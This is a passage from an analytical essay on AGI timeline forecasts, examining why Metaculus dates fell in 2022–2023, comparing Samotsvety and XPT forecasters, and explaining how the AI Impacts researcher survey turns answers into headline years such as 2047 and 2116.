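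If the forecast date moves *s* years earlier each year, the wait shrinks by *s* + 1 years each year, because the present also moves forward by one. A wait of *G* years therefore reaches zero after *G*/(*s* + 1) years. With *s* = 5.5, the wait shrinks by 6.5 years a year. The line reached zero about two and a half years after the post, so in March 2023 it must have shown a wait of about 16.5 years and a date of about 2039. Metaculus was actually showing about 2033, so the line was already some six years later than the newest data when the extrapolation began.

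The result also depended heavily on which data were used. A first download had given a slope of 6.5 years per year and an arrival date in mid-2025. Gwern, a well-known pseudonymous writer on AI, pointed out that the plot looked like an upside-down V, with forecasts drifting later through 2021 and then dropping steeply. Gabe M then refitted the line using only forecasts from 2022 onwards, which gave a slope of 16 years per year and an arrival date of 31 October 2023. This line matches the ten-year wait of March 2023, because the wait would shrink by 17 years per year (16 from the forecasts moving earlier and 1 from time passing) and reach zero in about seven months, but its arrival date was even less plausible.

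Another user, dsj, thought the choice of model could predetermine the answer. In dsj's view, the same points could show one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a flat or slowly falling stretch, and they were too noisy to date the turn to a particular month. The dated readings partly support this. There was a steep drop in spring 2022, but the strong date then moved roughly another seven years earlier between the end of October and 24 March, and levelled off only after that.

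Extending a falling line always produces an arrival date, because any falling line eventually meets the present. The method also assumes that forecasters will keep being surprised in the same direction at the same rate. If they knew that, they should already have lowered their forecasts. A commenter in the thread mentioned a common version of this argument, "if you are going to update update all the way".

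Both 31 October 2023 and 9 October 2025 passed without a resolution. On 30 October 2025, three weeks after the date given by the longer-range prediction, the strong date was June 2033 and the weak date was 17 October 2027. Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim AGI before the end of that year. Since spring 2023 the strong date had moved about 20 months later, or roughly eight months per year, whereas the regression had it moving five and a half years earlier per year.

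People also disagreed about how useful the dates were. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Guy Raveh wrote that they were no more informative to him than a coin flip. Gabriel Mukobi saw them as rough averages of informed opinion, worth watching for changes. Vasco Grilo checked Metaculus's record on resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. A year before resolution, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The Metaculus Prediction, which gives better forecasters more weight, scored 0.107 on the same questions. There were only 13 questions, and none involved predicting a date decades away, so this is thin evidence on either side. It does favour using the AGI dates as Mukobi did, as a record of opinion, over taking them at face value.

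In the same discussion, on 26 March 2023, a user called titotal offered a rival forecast that there would be no AGI for at least ten years, and that a bubble in AI investment would burst or fade when people found the limits of deep learning. In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard replied that it was too early to judge the bubble but that the prediction still looked good. The AGI part had never been far from the Metaculus forecast. The median was about ten years away in March 2023, so the community gave titotal roughly even odds, and the odds were slightly better in October 2025, when the median was June 2033. By October 2026 the median was November 2030 and the 75% date October 2036, so the community's probability of no strong AGI before late March 2033 had fallen to between 25% and 50%.

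## Why the Metaculus dates fell

Observers gave four explanations for why the Metaculus dates fell in 2022 and 2023. AI systems may have improved faster than forecasters expected. People who already expected AGI sooner may have joined the site. Alarm may have spread through the online community that many of the forecasters belong to. And some forecasters may have changed their minds about how the questions would resolve rather than about AI. All four can be true, but only faster progress gives an outsider a direct reason to expect AGI sooner.

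### New models

The weak date dropped from the 2040s to 2033 at about the time that three new AI systems came out, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) lists as DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla. DALL-E 2 and PaLM were better versions of existing kinds of system, an image generator and a language model. Chinchilla was more informative about the future because its paper suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently, and that a small change would probably give better results from the same computing power. If so, forecasters had reason to expect more from every later model, whatever its budget.

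Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, doubted that the new systems justified such a large change. The forecast had gone from about 20 years away to about 10 in a week, but the systems did not seem to him more important than the original DALL-E or GPT-3, and he could think of four or five equally exciting events in the past decade. He added that he was no expert and that the releases might justify it.

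To estimate how much evidence the drop required, suppose that weak AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The chance of arrival within ten years is then 29% if the median is 20 years away and 50% if the median is ten years away. To go from 29% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 2.4 times as likely if weak AGI is coming within ten years as if it is further off. Three impressive releases could plausibly amount to that, but five pieces of evidence, each that strong, would take the forecaster from 29% to 97%. Either the earlier events should have moved the forecast a good deal, or the April releases should have moved it less.

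The question's earlier history suggests that the April 2022 drop was partly a correction. The median was 2032 in August 2020, a few months after OpenAI presented GPT-3, and had climbed to 2047 by October 2021. In the simple model, a forecaster who learns nothing new moves the date one year later for each year that passes, so 14 months without news would have added 14 months, not 15 years. One observer guessed in April 2022 that forecasters had been waiting for OpenAI to announce GPT-4, had lost confidence when it didn't, and had then treated PaLM as the equivalent. If that is right, much of the drop reversed an earlier overreaction to the lack of news.

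The strong question has a different timing problem, because its dates may have started falling before the new models came out. In the LessWrong thread on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Gwern placed the turn from rising to falling dates around December 2021 and could not find an event to explain it. Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2, Gato and Flamingo, another DeepMind model, all came out in February 2022 or later. The best suggestion in the thread was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its intermediate steps and was starting to attract attention at about that time. Nobody can date the turn to a particular month, so the timing is a puzzle for the new-models explanation but doesn't refute it.

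GPT-4 is more likely than ChatGPT to have moved the forecasts. The weak question's date moved by at most fourteen months around ChatGPT's release and by up to two years around GPT-4's. GPT-4 was also directly relevant to the questions' criteria. It accepted images, which the weak question's SAT test requires, and it came close to the strong question's MMLU threshold.

### New forecasters

The number of people forecasting the weak question rose 25% in one month of spring 2022, from 284 to 354. About 60 people joined within a few days. Metaculus gives recent forecasts most of the weight, so 70 newcomers could move the median a lot. If theirs were the 70 latest forecasts, they would have held about 88% of the total weight, and the median would have been close to their view even if none of the other 284 people had changed their minds.

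That is an upper limit, since some of the 284 also updated during those weeks and so regained their influence. The count also doesn't measure what the newcomers believed. They probably expected AGI sooner than the people already there, because they arrived when the new models and the falling date were attracting attention, and people who find AI alarming are more likely to look for such a question. Their arrival would matter less in a prediction market, because anyone who disagreed with them could bet against them.

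To separate the effect of newcomers from that of people changing their minds, an analyst would need every forecast on the question, with its date and an anonymous label for the forecaster. The analyst could then recompute the median using only forecasts from the 284 people who had forecast before the surge. Any change in that group's median would come from changes of mind, and the rest of the drop would come from newcomers. Repeating the calculation with equal weights would show how much the recency formula had magnified the change.

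Even these data would not show whether someone who entered 2045 in 2021 and never came back still believed it or had forgotten about the question. Those who came back to update are not a representative sample either, because people whose opinions have changed have more reason to return.

Some people with established views did change their forecasts. One forecaster on the weak question moved from 2034 to 2026 in May 2022. *Updating my AI timelines* is by someone who had offered to bet against people with short timelines and changed his views substantially within the same year. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* described moving their median from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035. The commenter had once given a 30% chance that language models would stop improving with size, and abandoned most of that doubt after GPT-2, GPT-3 and Minerva, a mathematics model. But people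 whose views stay the same seldom write about it, so a collection of such stories makes changes of mind look more common than they were.

### Alarm within one community

Alexander also suggested a cause that had little to do with the new models. Many Metaculus AI forecasters read LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a central subject. A debate there between its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already moved the forecast on a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points. At the start of April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that he now expected AI to arrive fairly soon and probably kill everyone. Alexander thought the post contained almost nothing new about timelines, but that its tone affected readers much more than earlier posts had. He worried about an information cascade in "an insular group", but said he did not know whether such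 things move forecasts.

In an information cascade, people treat one another's opinions as separate evidence when the opinions share a source. Suppose a technical result should triple the odds that AGI will come soon, and ten people read it and announce, one after another, that they have changed their minds. An onlooker who cannot judge the result counts each announcement as a modest reason to update, multiplying the odds by 1.5 each time and by about 58 in total. Another commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* pointed out that this onlooker should partly reverse the update. Extending the trend in one's own opinions would make the error larger.

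There are signs that forecasters copied one another. The person who moved to 2026 mentioned deferring "somewhat" to the Metaculus community. In written arguments from the XPT forecasting tournament, which Hadshar quotes, one team gave as a reason for shorter timelines that the median on Metaculus's weak question had moved six years closer that year. The same team noted that Metaculus's strong date had moved 15 years closer in recent months, and also cited the AI Impacts survey and Ajeya Cotra's revised estimate. Forecasters elsewhere were thus treating the fall on Metaculus as evidence, while responding to much of the same news themselves.

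However, deferring to better-informed people is often sensible, and copying does not explain what starts a change of opinion. A panic should also fade, but the weak date reached 2033 in April and 2029 in June, and no later reading returned to the 2040s. That counts against a brief scare, though not against lasting alarm in the community. The timing does not show whether Yudkowsky's post or the three models moved the forecasts, because they all appeared within a few weeks of each other. A better test is whether experienced forecasters outside this community reacted to the models in the same way.

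### What the questions require

The forecaster who moved from 2034 to 2026 gave a reason that had more to do with the question than the technology. The weak question requires a single system that can handle both language and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the forecaster had thought researchers might never be interested in combining them. The question could then have stayed open for years after labs had every necessary ability. In May 2022, DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could hold a conversation, play Atari games and control a robot arm. After that, the forecaster saw little reason to keep allowing for a long delay.

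An outsider may learn very little from such a change in the forecast about when machines will match people, even if the change is reasonable. Critics of Metaculus argued that Gato combined methods that other researchers had published in the previous few years, so forecasters who were following the field should have expected something like it. But forecasters who knew such a system was possible could still learn something from a lab's decision to build it.

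Gato can account for only a small part of the fall. The weak date had already fallen to early 2032 before Gato. Even if Gato caused the entire drop from there to January 2029 by 19 June, it accounts for three of the nearly 14 years by which the date fell from October 2042. The strong question does not involve a video game, yet its date fell even further.

Months after Gato came out, one XPT team still argued that probably nobody would aim for exactly the four abilities required. The team, whose question also included *Montezuma's Revenge*, thought the world might have to wait for a much better system that had those abilities as a by-product. A lab with such a system might not bother to test it on the game. Another team added that researchers might choose a different game.

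After GPT-4, the same gap between the criteria and the ordinary idea of AGI caused the opposite confusion. Under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Jonathan Yan asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald answered that forecasters were predicting only the listed tests. David Mathers pointed out that the tests matter little in themselves. People care about them because they presume that a system able to pass would also transform work and research, so a forecast of the tests is useful only to the extent that this presumption is right.

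### Should a good forecast drift?

Forecasters who can foresee a change of mind should already have made it. More exactly, a current probability should equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later, each weighted by how likely one is to hold it. Writing *P*<sub>now</sub> for today's probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date, the rule is

*P*<sub>now</sub> = E[*P*<sub>later</sub>],

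where E means the expected value. If forecasters could have foreseen the steady fall in the Metaculus dates, the forecasts were breaking this rule.

Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that the rule fixes only the average change in a forecast, not its most likely direction. Someone who gives an election candidate a 60% chance can rightly expect the next piece of news to raise this to 63%, as long as there is a smaller chance that it will lower it to 54%. If the rise is twice as likely as the drop, the average stays at 60%, because the drop is twice as large.

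A run of earlier dates is not proof of bad forecasting. Each day without AGI rules out an early arrival and pushes the forecast date slightly later. But AGI forecasts also have a long tail of late dates, which new information usually makes less likely. The forecast date then tends to move earlier in small steps, with an occasional large move later.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that nobody should ever think there is more than a 1/*x* chance that their probability for something will later grow by a factor of *x*, so the chance of its doubling can be at most 50%. A commenter on the essay applied the same reasoning to a probability that rises and then falls back. A rise from 20% to 30% can be at most two-thirds likely and a fall from 30% to 20% at most seven-eighths likely, so ten such round trips should have less than a 0.5% chance.

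The date on the weak question made one large swing, from 2033 in 2020 to the 2040s and back. Under the simple model above, the chance of weak AGI by 2033 would have fallen from 50% to about 31% and then recovered. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could have given that fall and recovery as much as a 45% chance in advance. Many more swings of that size would be needed to show that the forecasts were mostly noise.

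In Metaculus question 4815, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), users predicted the AGI date that the site's top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When the question closed on 26 April 2022, the median prediction from 81 forecasters was May 2035, with half of the probability between May 2031 and October 2040. The top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030, nearly five years before the median and before the start of that range.

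On its own, this is a mild surprise. With a calibrated forecast, the actual date should fall before the middle 50% range a quarter of the time, and the curve gave about a 20% chance to June 2030 or earlier. Averaged over the 21 months the question was open, the community also scored better than a flat guess would have.

June 2030 is close to the weak question's median in early July 2022 (March 2029) and about nine years earlier than the strong question's that October, so question 4815 probably followed the weak definition. Five days before question 4815 closed, the weak question's median was 30 January 2032. A forecaster who expected no drift would have given roughly that date, but the 81 users gave a date more than three years later. Either they expected the April drop to reverse, or some of them had last updated before it happened. This gap accounts for about three years of the nearly five-year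 miss, and further movement between April and July accounts for under two.

The result is also evidence about who was moving the dates. The top forecasters' date of June 2030 was about 15 months later than the whole community's date at the beginning of July, if both refer to the weak question. Forecasters with good records were more cautious, but they had made most of the same shift.

Yudkowsky had ridiculed the April movement. He said that better reasoners spend their lives watching others slowly reach conclusions that were available years earlier, and wondered whether Metaculus forecasters would do better by predicting their own forecast three years ahead. A critic replied that predicting a further five-year fall at some point within three years was not impressive, and gave it an 80% chance himself because the median swung so much. Others objected that Yudkowsky had published no probabilities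 that could be scored. By July 2025 the weak date had fallen about five years, to May 2027, which fits his complaint, but one correct guess about direction is little evidence of skill.

### Whether GPT-4 was news

Carlsmith's essay, written two months after GPT-4 came out, is about the risk of human extinction from AI, but its argument also applies to timelines. He had noticed that many people became much more worried after using GPT-4. This made sense if they had not expected AI to improve so quickly. But researchers had published scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, data and computing power, by 2020 at the latest. Anyone who believed them should have expected a model like GPT-4 and allowed for it in advance.

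In his example, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their present estimate should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If the model does turn out to be frightening, they should move only from 42% to 50%. If they instead jump from 10% to 50%, their earlier estimate did not account for what they already expected.

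If someone gives a piece of evidence probability *q* beforehand, seeing it can multiply their probability for anything else by at most 1/*q*. The Metaculus chance of strong AGI by October 2031 rose from a little over 30% in October 2022 to 50% in spring 2023, a factor of about 1.6. If the same people were forecasting throughout, they could justify that rise only if they had thought the winter's developments, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, at most about 60% likely. Someone who started from the same forecast but had been 80% sure of those developments could have justified raising it to only about 39%.

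Carlsmith believed he had made this mistake himself. Given his explicit beliefs, the new models were not much of a surprise, but when he used one, "some part" of him was surprised. He now gives more weight to how he expects to feel when he meets a future system, because his future self will know more. But he allows for exceptions. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will be terrified on the plane, and should not raise their estimate of the chance of a crash today because of that.

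One answer is that most people had no way of knowing that the claims were true. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* wrote that, before the public could use these systems, AGI news had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams. People had to use the systems to learn that GPT-4 worked and that IBM's Watson, also the subject of great claims, did not. This is a good defence of the general public but a weaker one of Metaculus users who had followed AI for years, although many of the forecasters in spring 2023 were new.

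Someone could have believed in scaling in 2020, still expected AGI to take a long time, and had good reason to shorten that forecast by 2023. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalled an argument for a long delay that was common between about 2018 and 2021. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, which nobody would pay, so progress would stall unless AGI came first. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months, so the trend could continue much longer before runs became too expensive. Chinchilla then showed that the early scaling laws had underestimated the return on computing power.

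Another objection is that forecasters should also update when expected advances don't happen. Some people expected GPT-4 in about February 2023, and it came out roughly on time, so only its quality relative to expectations should have changed their forecasts. Around 2015 and 2016, many people expected self-driving vehicles to put truck drivers out of work within three to five years. One commenter complained that when this didn't happen, hardly anybody lengthened their AGI timelines. If forecasters move their dates earlier after successes but don't move them later after failures, the dates will drift earlier even when progress is as fast as they should have expected.

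### Two groups outside Metaculus

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with a strong record, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. On 21 January 2023, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, eight members made new AGI forecasts, which Samotsvety (2023) compared with the team's last published estimate. Nearly the same people took part both times, so newcomers cannot explain much of the difference.

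| Chance of AGI | Earlier estimate | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | not given | 31% |
| By late 2042 | 32% | about 50% |
| By 2050 | not given | 63% |
| By 2100 | 73% | 81% |

The figure of about 50% comes from the members' median years, which averaged 2041. The team now gave AGI the same chance of arriving within seven years as it had previously given it of arriving within 20. It defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person who had access to experts and better general knowledge than 95% of the population.

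The team gave several reasons. Members had spent more time thinking, including about whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments. They relied less on statistical rules for events that have never happened, and more on year-by-year reasoning about AI progress, a possible slowdown and a possible war over Taiwan. They had also used the latest systems a lot and seen what others were building with them. Microsoft was also discussing a further large investment in OpenAI. Reasons like these would support the new-models explanation, and they show that a stable group could change its forecast a lot without GPT-4.

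The case has limits because the eight members disagreed widely, with medians from 2034 to 2060, and people who think AI is important may have been more likely to take part. Most members had also read Carlsmith's report on the risks of AI, which suggests that they shared some reading with the LessWrong community.

The XPT is the closest thing to a comparison group. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other catastrophic risks. Over four months and four stages, they made individual forecasts and then revised them in teams. Hadshar reports that the organisers gave prizes for well-argued explanations. For questions too distant to score, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say. Participants therefore had a reason to put effort into AGI questions without waiting for AGI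 to arrive, which Metaculus could not offer. However, one participant writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* of paying little attention to the rewards for influential comments.

| Group | Forecasters | Median date for advanced AI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| All experts | 23 to 24 | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 |

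When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, Metaculus showed 2040 for its strong question, and even the experts gave a later date. All the participants had seen that spring's releases, and their written arguments mention Gato and DALL-E 2. Forecasters could therefore see the same evidence without settling on a date near 2030. One XPT team knew that its question was easier than the strong Metaculus one, whose median was then 2043, and so could predict that Metaculus would give an earlier date. The team still thought Metaculus was underestimating how hard it is for one system to do several different things well.

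Discussion did not lead all the forecasters to agree more closely either. The spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38% during the tournament, but the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. Some participants extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous two years, while others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had failed.

This comparison shows that the Metaculus dates were unusual, but it doesn't show whether the change in them was. The XPT began after the spring releases, so it has no earlier forecasts, and the superforecasters may have expected AGI much later before then. The superforecasters' reputation also comes mainly from short-range questions on politics and economics.

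A survey of the participants between November 2022 and February 2023 produced much later dates, even though ChatGPT came out near its start. The superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, and the experts' was 25%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the economy to the same degree, which is far more demanding than passing Metaculus's four tests. Some superforecasters also gave inconsistent answers. About 26% gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later.

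## How the researcher survey turns answers into a year

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed each answered once, and every reply counted equally, so a rush of newcomers could not move the result as it could on Metaculus. The organisers calculated the year 2047 from the replies, so it need not be a year that any respondent named. It depends on whom they contacted, how they worded the question and how they combined the replies.

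### Who received the survey

For the 2022 survey, the organisers collected the email addresses of people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. They wrote to a random half, because they were splitting the list evenly with another survey team, and 738 people responded. In 2023 they tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They had working addresses for 18,459 of about 21,800 people, and 2,778 of those they reached (15%) answered at least one question.

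AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the organisers offered $50 to 1,003 researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone the $50. The survey took about 16 minutes.

Since 85% of the people contacted didn't reply, those who did might hold unusual views. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most of these traits had no significant link to forecasts, but respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39%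 of the HLMI respondents who gave a region. If that share had been a few percentage points higher, the result would have been less than a year earlier.

This check cannot detect a difference of opinion between people with similar careers. The organisers tried to prevent such a difference by telling recipients only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, although the emails also linked to the earlier surveys. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but most of the forecasts came from people who had not thought about the question at length.

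### What each person had to answer

To keep the survey short, the organisers gave each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023 they got 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, from different people. In 2022 they got 461 and 202. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have had similar opinions about AI, so any large difference between their answers comes from the questions.

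HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL requires the same for every occupation. For both, respondents had to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The questions differed in two other ways. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The FAOL group, unlike the HLMI group, first forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then did the same for a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

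The organisers also randomly assigned each respondent one of two question forms. Half got the *fixed-probabilities* form and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI or FAOL to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the *fixed-years* form and estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. The 40 was a mistake in an early survey, which the organisers kept so that results would stay comparable.

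The table shows the median answers before any processing, from a reanalysis of the 2023 data by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
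| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The top three rows and the bottom three come from different people, whose answers disagree. For HLMI, the typical person asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while the typical person asked for a probability gave only a 30% chance by then. The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in this table, so it doesn't come from the later calculations.

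### From three numbers to a curve

Both forms of the question give three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers discarded answers that made no sense, such as a probability that fell over time, and corrected obvious mistakes, such as "2033" when they had asked for a number of years. They recorded "never" as 100 million years.

The organisers then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. Gamma distributions describe waiting times. They start at zero, rise, and can have a long tail of late dates. Each curve has only two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually misses a third. The organisers therefore chose the curve with the smallest total squared error in probability.

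Fitting a gamma curve to a respondent's answers can distort them. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. But when he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

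The organisers next averaged the curves into an aggregate forecast, taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. The headline year is when this average reaches 50%.

The organisers could not sensibly have averaged the years instead of the probabilities. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000, and three people out of roughly 390 writing "never" would be enough to produce that. When the organisers average probabilities, a person who says "never" contributes 0% to every year, which limits their effect on the result. Grace and colleagues found that the exact number they substituted for "never" made no difference.

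### An example with two people

The simplest gamma curve is the exponential, which gives the event the same chance in every year until it happens. If a person's median is *m* years, their chance of HLMI within *t* years is

1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>.

Suppose that only two people answer. Ada has a median of 10 years and Ben has a median of 100. The average of their curves reaches 50% when

2<sup>−*t*/10</sup> + 2<sup>−*t*/100</sup> = 1,

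which gives *t* ≈ 26 years. By then Ada's chance is 83.5% and Ben's is 16.5%. The headline is much closer to Ada's median than to Ben's, and well below 55, the plain average of the two.

Now let one of them change their mind:

| Ada's median | Ben's median | Aggregate median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 years | 26 years |
| 5 years | 100 years | 16 years |
| 10 years | 50 years | 20 years |
| 10 years | 1,000 years | 49 years |

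When Ada's forecast moves five years earlier and Ben's stays the same, the headline moves ten years earlier. When Ben's forecast moves 50 years earlier, the headline moves only six years earlier. A change in the headline can therefore differ from the change in a typical respondent's forecast.

Halving either Ada's or Ben's median adds about 14 percentage points to that person's chance by year 26, and so adds 7 points to the average. The headline year moves further when Ada's median is halved because the new average curve is flatter. By year 16 Ada's chance is already 89% and has little room to rise, while Ben's rises slowly, so the average takes ten years to rise by 7 points. When Ben's median is halved instead, Ada's chance is still rising quickly at year 20, and the average rises by the same amount in only six years.

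A simple rule follows for larger groups. If a person's chance of HLMI by some year is *p* and they halve their median time to HLMI, that chance rises by *p*(1 − *p*). The increase is largest, at 25 percentage points, for someone whose chance was 50%. The table applies this rule to 2047, which was 24 years away when the 2023 respondents answered.

| Old median | New median | Rise in that person's chance by 2047 |
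|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 points |
| 24 years | 12 years | 25 points |
| 200 years | 100 years | 7 points |
| 500 years | 250 years | 3 points |

A researcher whose median moves from 24 years away to 12 changes the average probability for 2047 about as much as eight researchers who each bring their date forward by 250 years. The headline year therefore depends mostly on researchers whose own medians are within a few decades of it. Those who expect HLMI almost at once, or not for centuries, could change their dates greatly and barely affect it.

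Different people's answers shape the early and late parts of the aggregate curve. With Ada at 10 years and Ben at 100, the average reaches 10% after about 3 years, and nine-tenths of that comes from Ada. It reaches 90% after about 232 years, when only Ben still has any doubt. Similarly, the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 in the real survey mainly reflects the minority who expected it very soon.

Averaging also hides the difference between uncertainty and disagreement. If one respondent were certain of 2030 and another certain of 2100, the average would look the same as the forecast of one person who gave each year a 50% chance. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. That 79-year spread reflects both individual respondents' uncertainty and disagreement among them.

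Adamczewski took the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean. His curves start lower and finish higher, because a few confident people no longer raise the early probabilities and lower the late ones. The year when the probability reaches 50% hardly changes for either HLMI or FAOL, so it is more robust than the dates on either side.

He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of the plain mean of the probabilities. When one person says 1% and another 10%, the plain mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the plain mean only falls to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. But many researchers answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer forces the geometric mean to 0% or 100%. The plain mean works with these answers, but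 it treats someone who thinks HLMI very unlikely by a given date almost the same as someone who thinks it nearly impossible.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

People who named years for fixed probabilities gave much earlier forecasts than people who named probabilities for fixed years. In the 2023 survey, the first group's combined curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, and the second group's in 2057. The first group also gave earlier forecasts in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which puts the published year, 2047, between the two groups' dates.

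The effect appears in questions about single occupations as well as those about all human tasks. For retail salespeople, the median respondent asked for a probability for 2043 answered 50%. Among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

One possible reason is that each form suggests an answer. People asked when the chance will reach 90% may assume that it will, while people asked for the chance ten years from now can simply enter 0%, as at least half of them did for full automation of labor (FAOL). If so, both groups were forming a forecast on the spot rather than reporting one they already had, which would fit with how few respondents had thought hard about the subject.

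The organisers used the same two forms in the same proportions in 2022, so this effect should largely cancel out when readers compare the two surveys, but it doesn't when they compare either survey with Metaculus, where forecasters shape a whole probability curve.

### All tasks or all jobs

The choice between HLMI and FAOL makes the largest difference, since their headline years, 2047 and 2116, are about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap but have not settled on one.

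One possible explanation for the gap is that the HLMI question assumes undisrupted science, while people who answered on FAOL were free to allow for war, economic collapse or a ban on AI research. The FAOL aggregate reaches only 20% in 2051, so it is below 20% in 2047, when the HLMI aggregate is at 50%. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to expect it to delay full automation past 2047 in at least three out of five of the futures where full automation would otherwise have come by then. That seems too high, though a milder fear of disruption could account for part of the gap.

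Another possible cause is the list of jobs. Someone who has just named the job that machines will find hardest, and dated it, is likely to give at least as late a date for all jobs. The gap opens before people reach the FAOL question, though, so the word "all" isn't the cause. The combined forecasts for surgeons and for AI researchers were both later than the one for HLMI, even though machines that outdo people at every task would outdo them at surgery and AI research. Thinking about a real job may bring to mind difficulties that "every task" does not. But the questions on single jobs also left out the assumption about science, so the survey can't separate these two explanations.

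Grace and colleagues add, from testing the questions, that people may picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated offer limited support for this. The most common group was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Respondents would probably have named more electricians and builders if physical skill had been their main concern.

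Finally, respondents may have read FAOL as a forecast of when machines will actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only what is feasible. Licensing rules, unions and customers' habits could keep people in a job long after a machine could do it.

The better estimate is 2047 if respondents confused feasibility with adoption, since their FAOL answers would then be about something other than AI's abilities, but 2116 if thinking through particular jobs made them more realistic. A rough check favours the earlier date. The organisers also asked respondents how long they had worked in their own area of AI and how much of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. At a constant rate of progress, the median answer put the respondent's own area at human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The check is weak because no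 one can say what share of research areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

The FAOL date is also less stable than the HLMI date. Most respondents put the probability of FAOL by 2100 near either 0% or 100%, so the aggregate rises slowly, from 20% in 2051 to 50% around 2110 in Adamczewski's recalculation and 80% in 2843. If every respondent's probabilities were five percentage points higher, the HLMI date would move about three years earlier and the FAOL date about ten years earlier.

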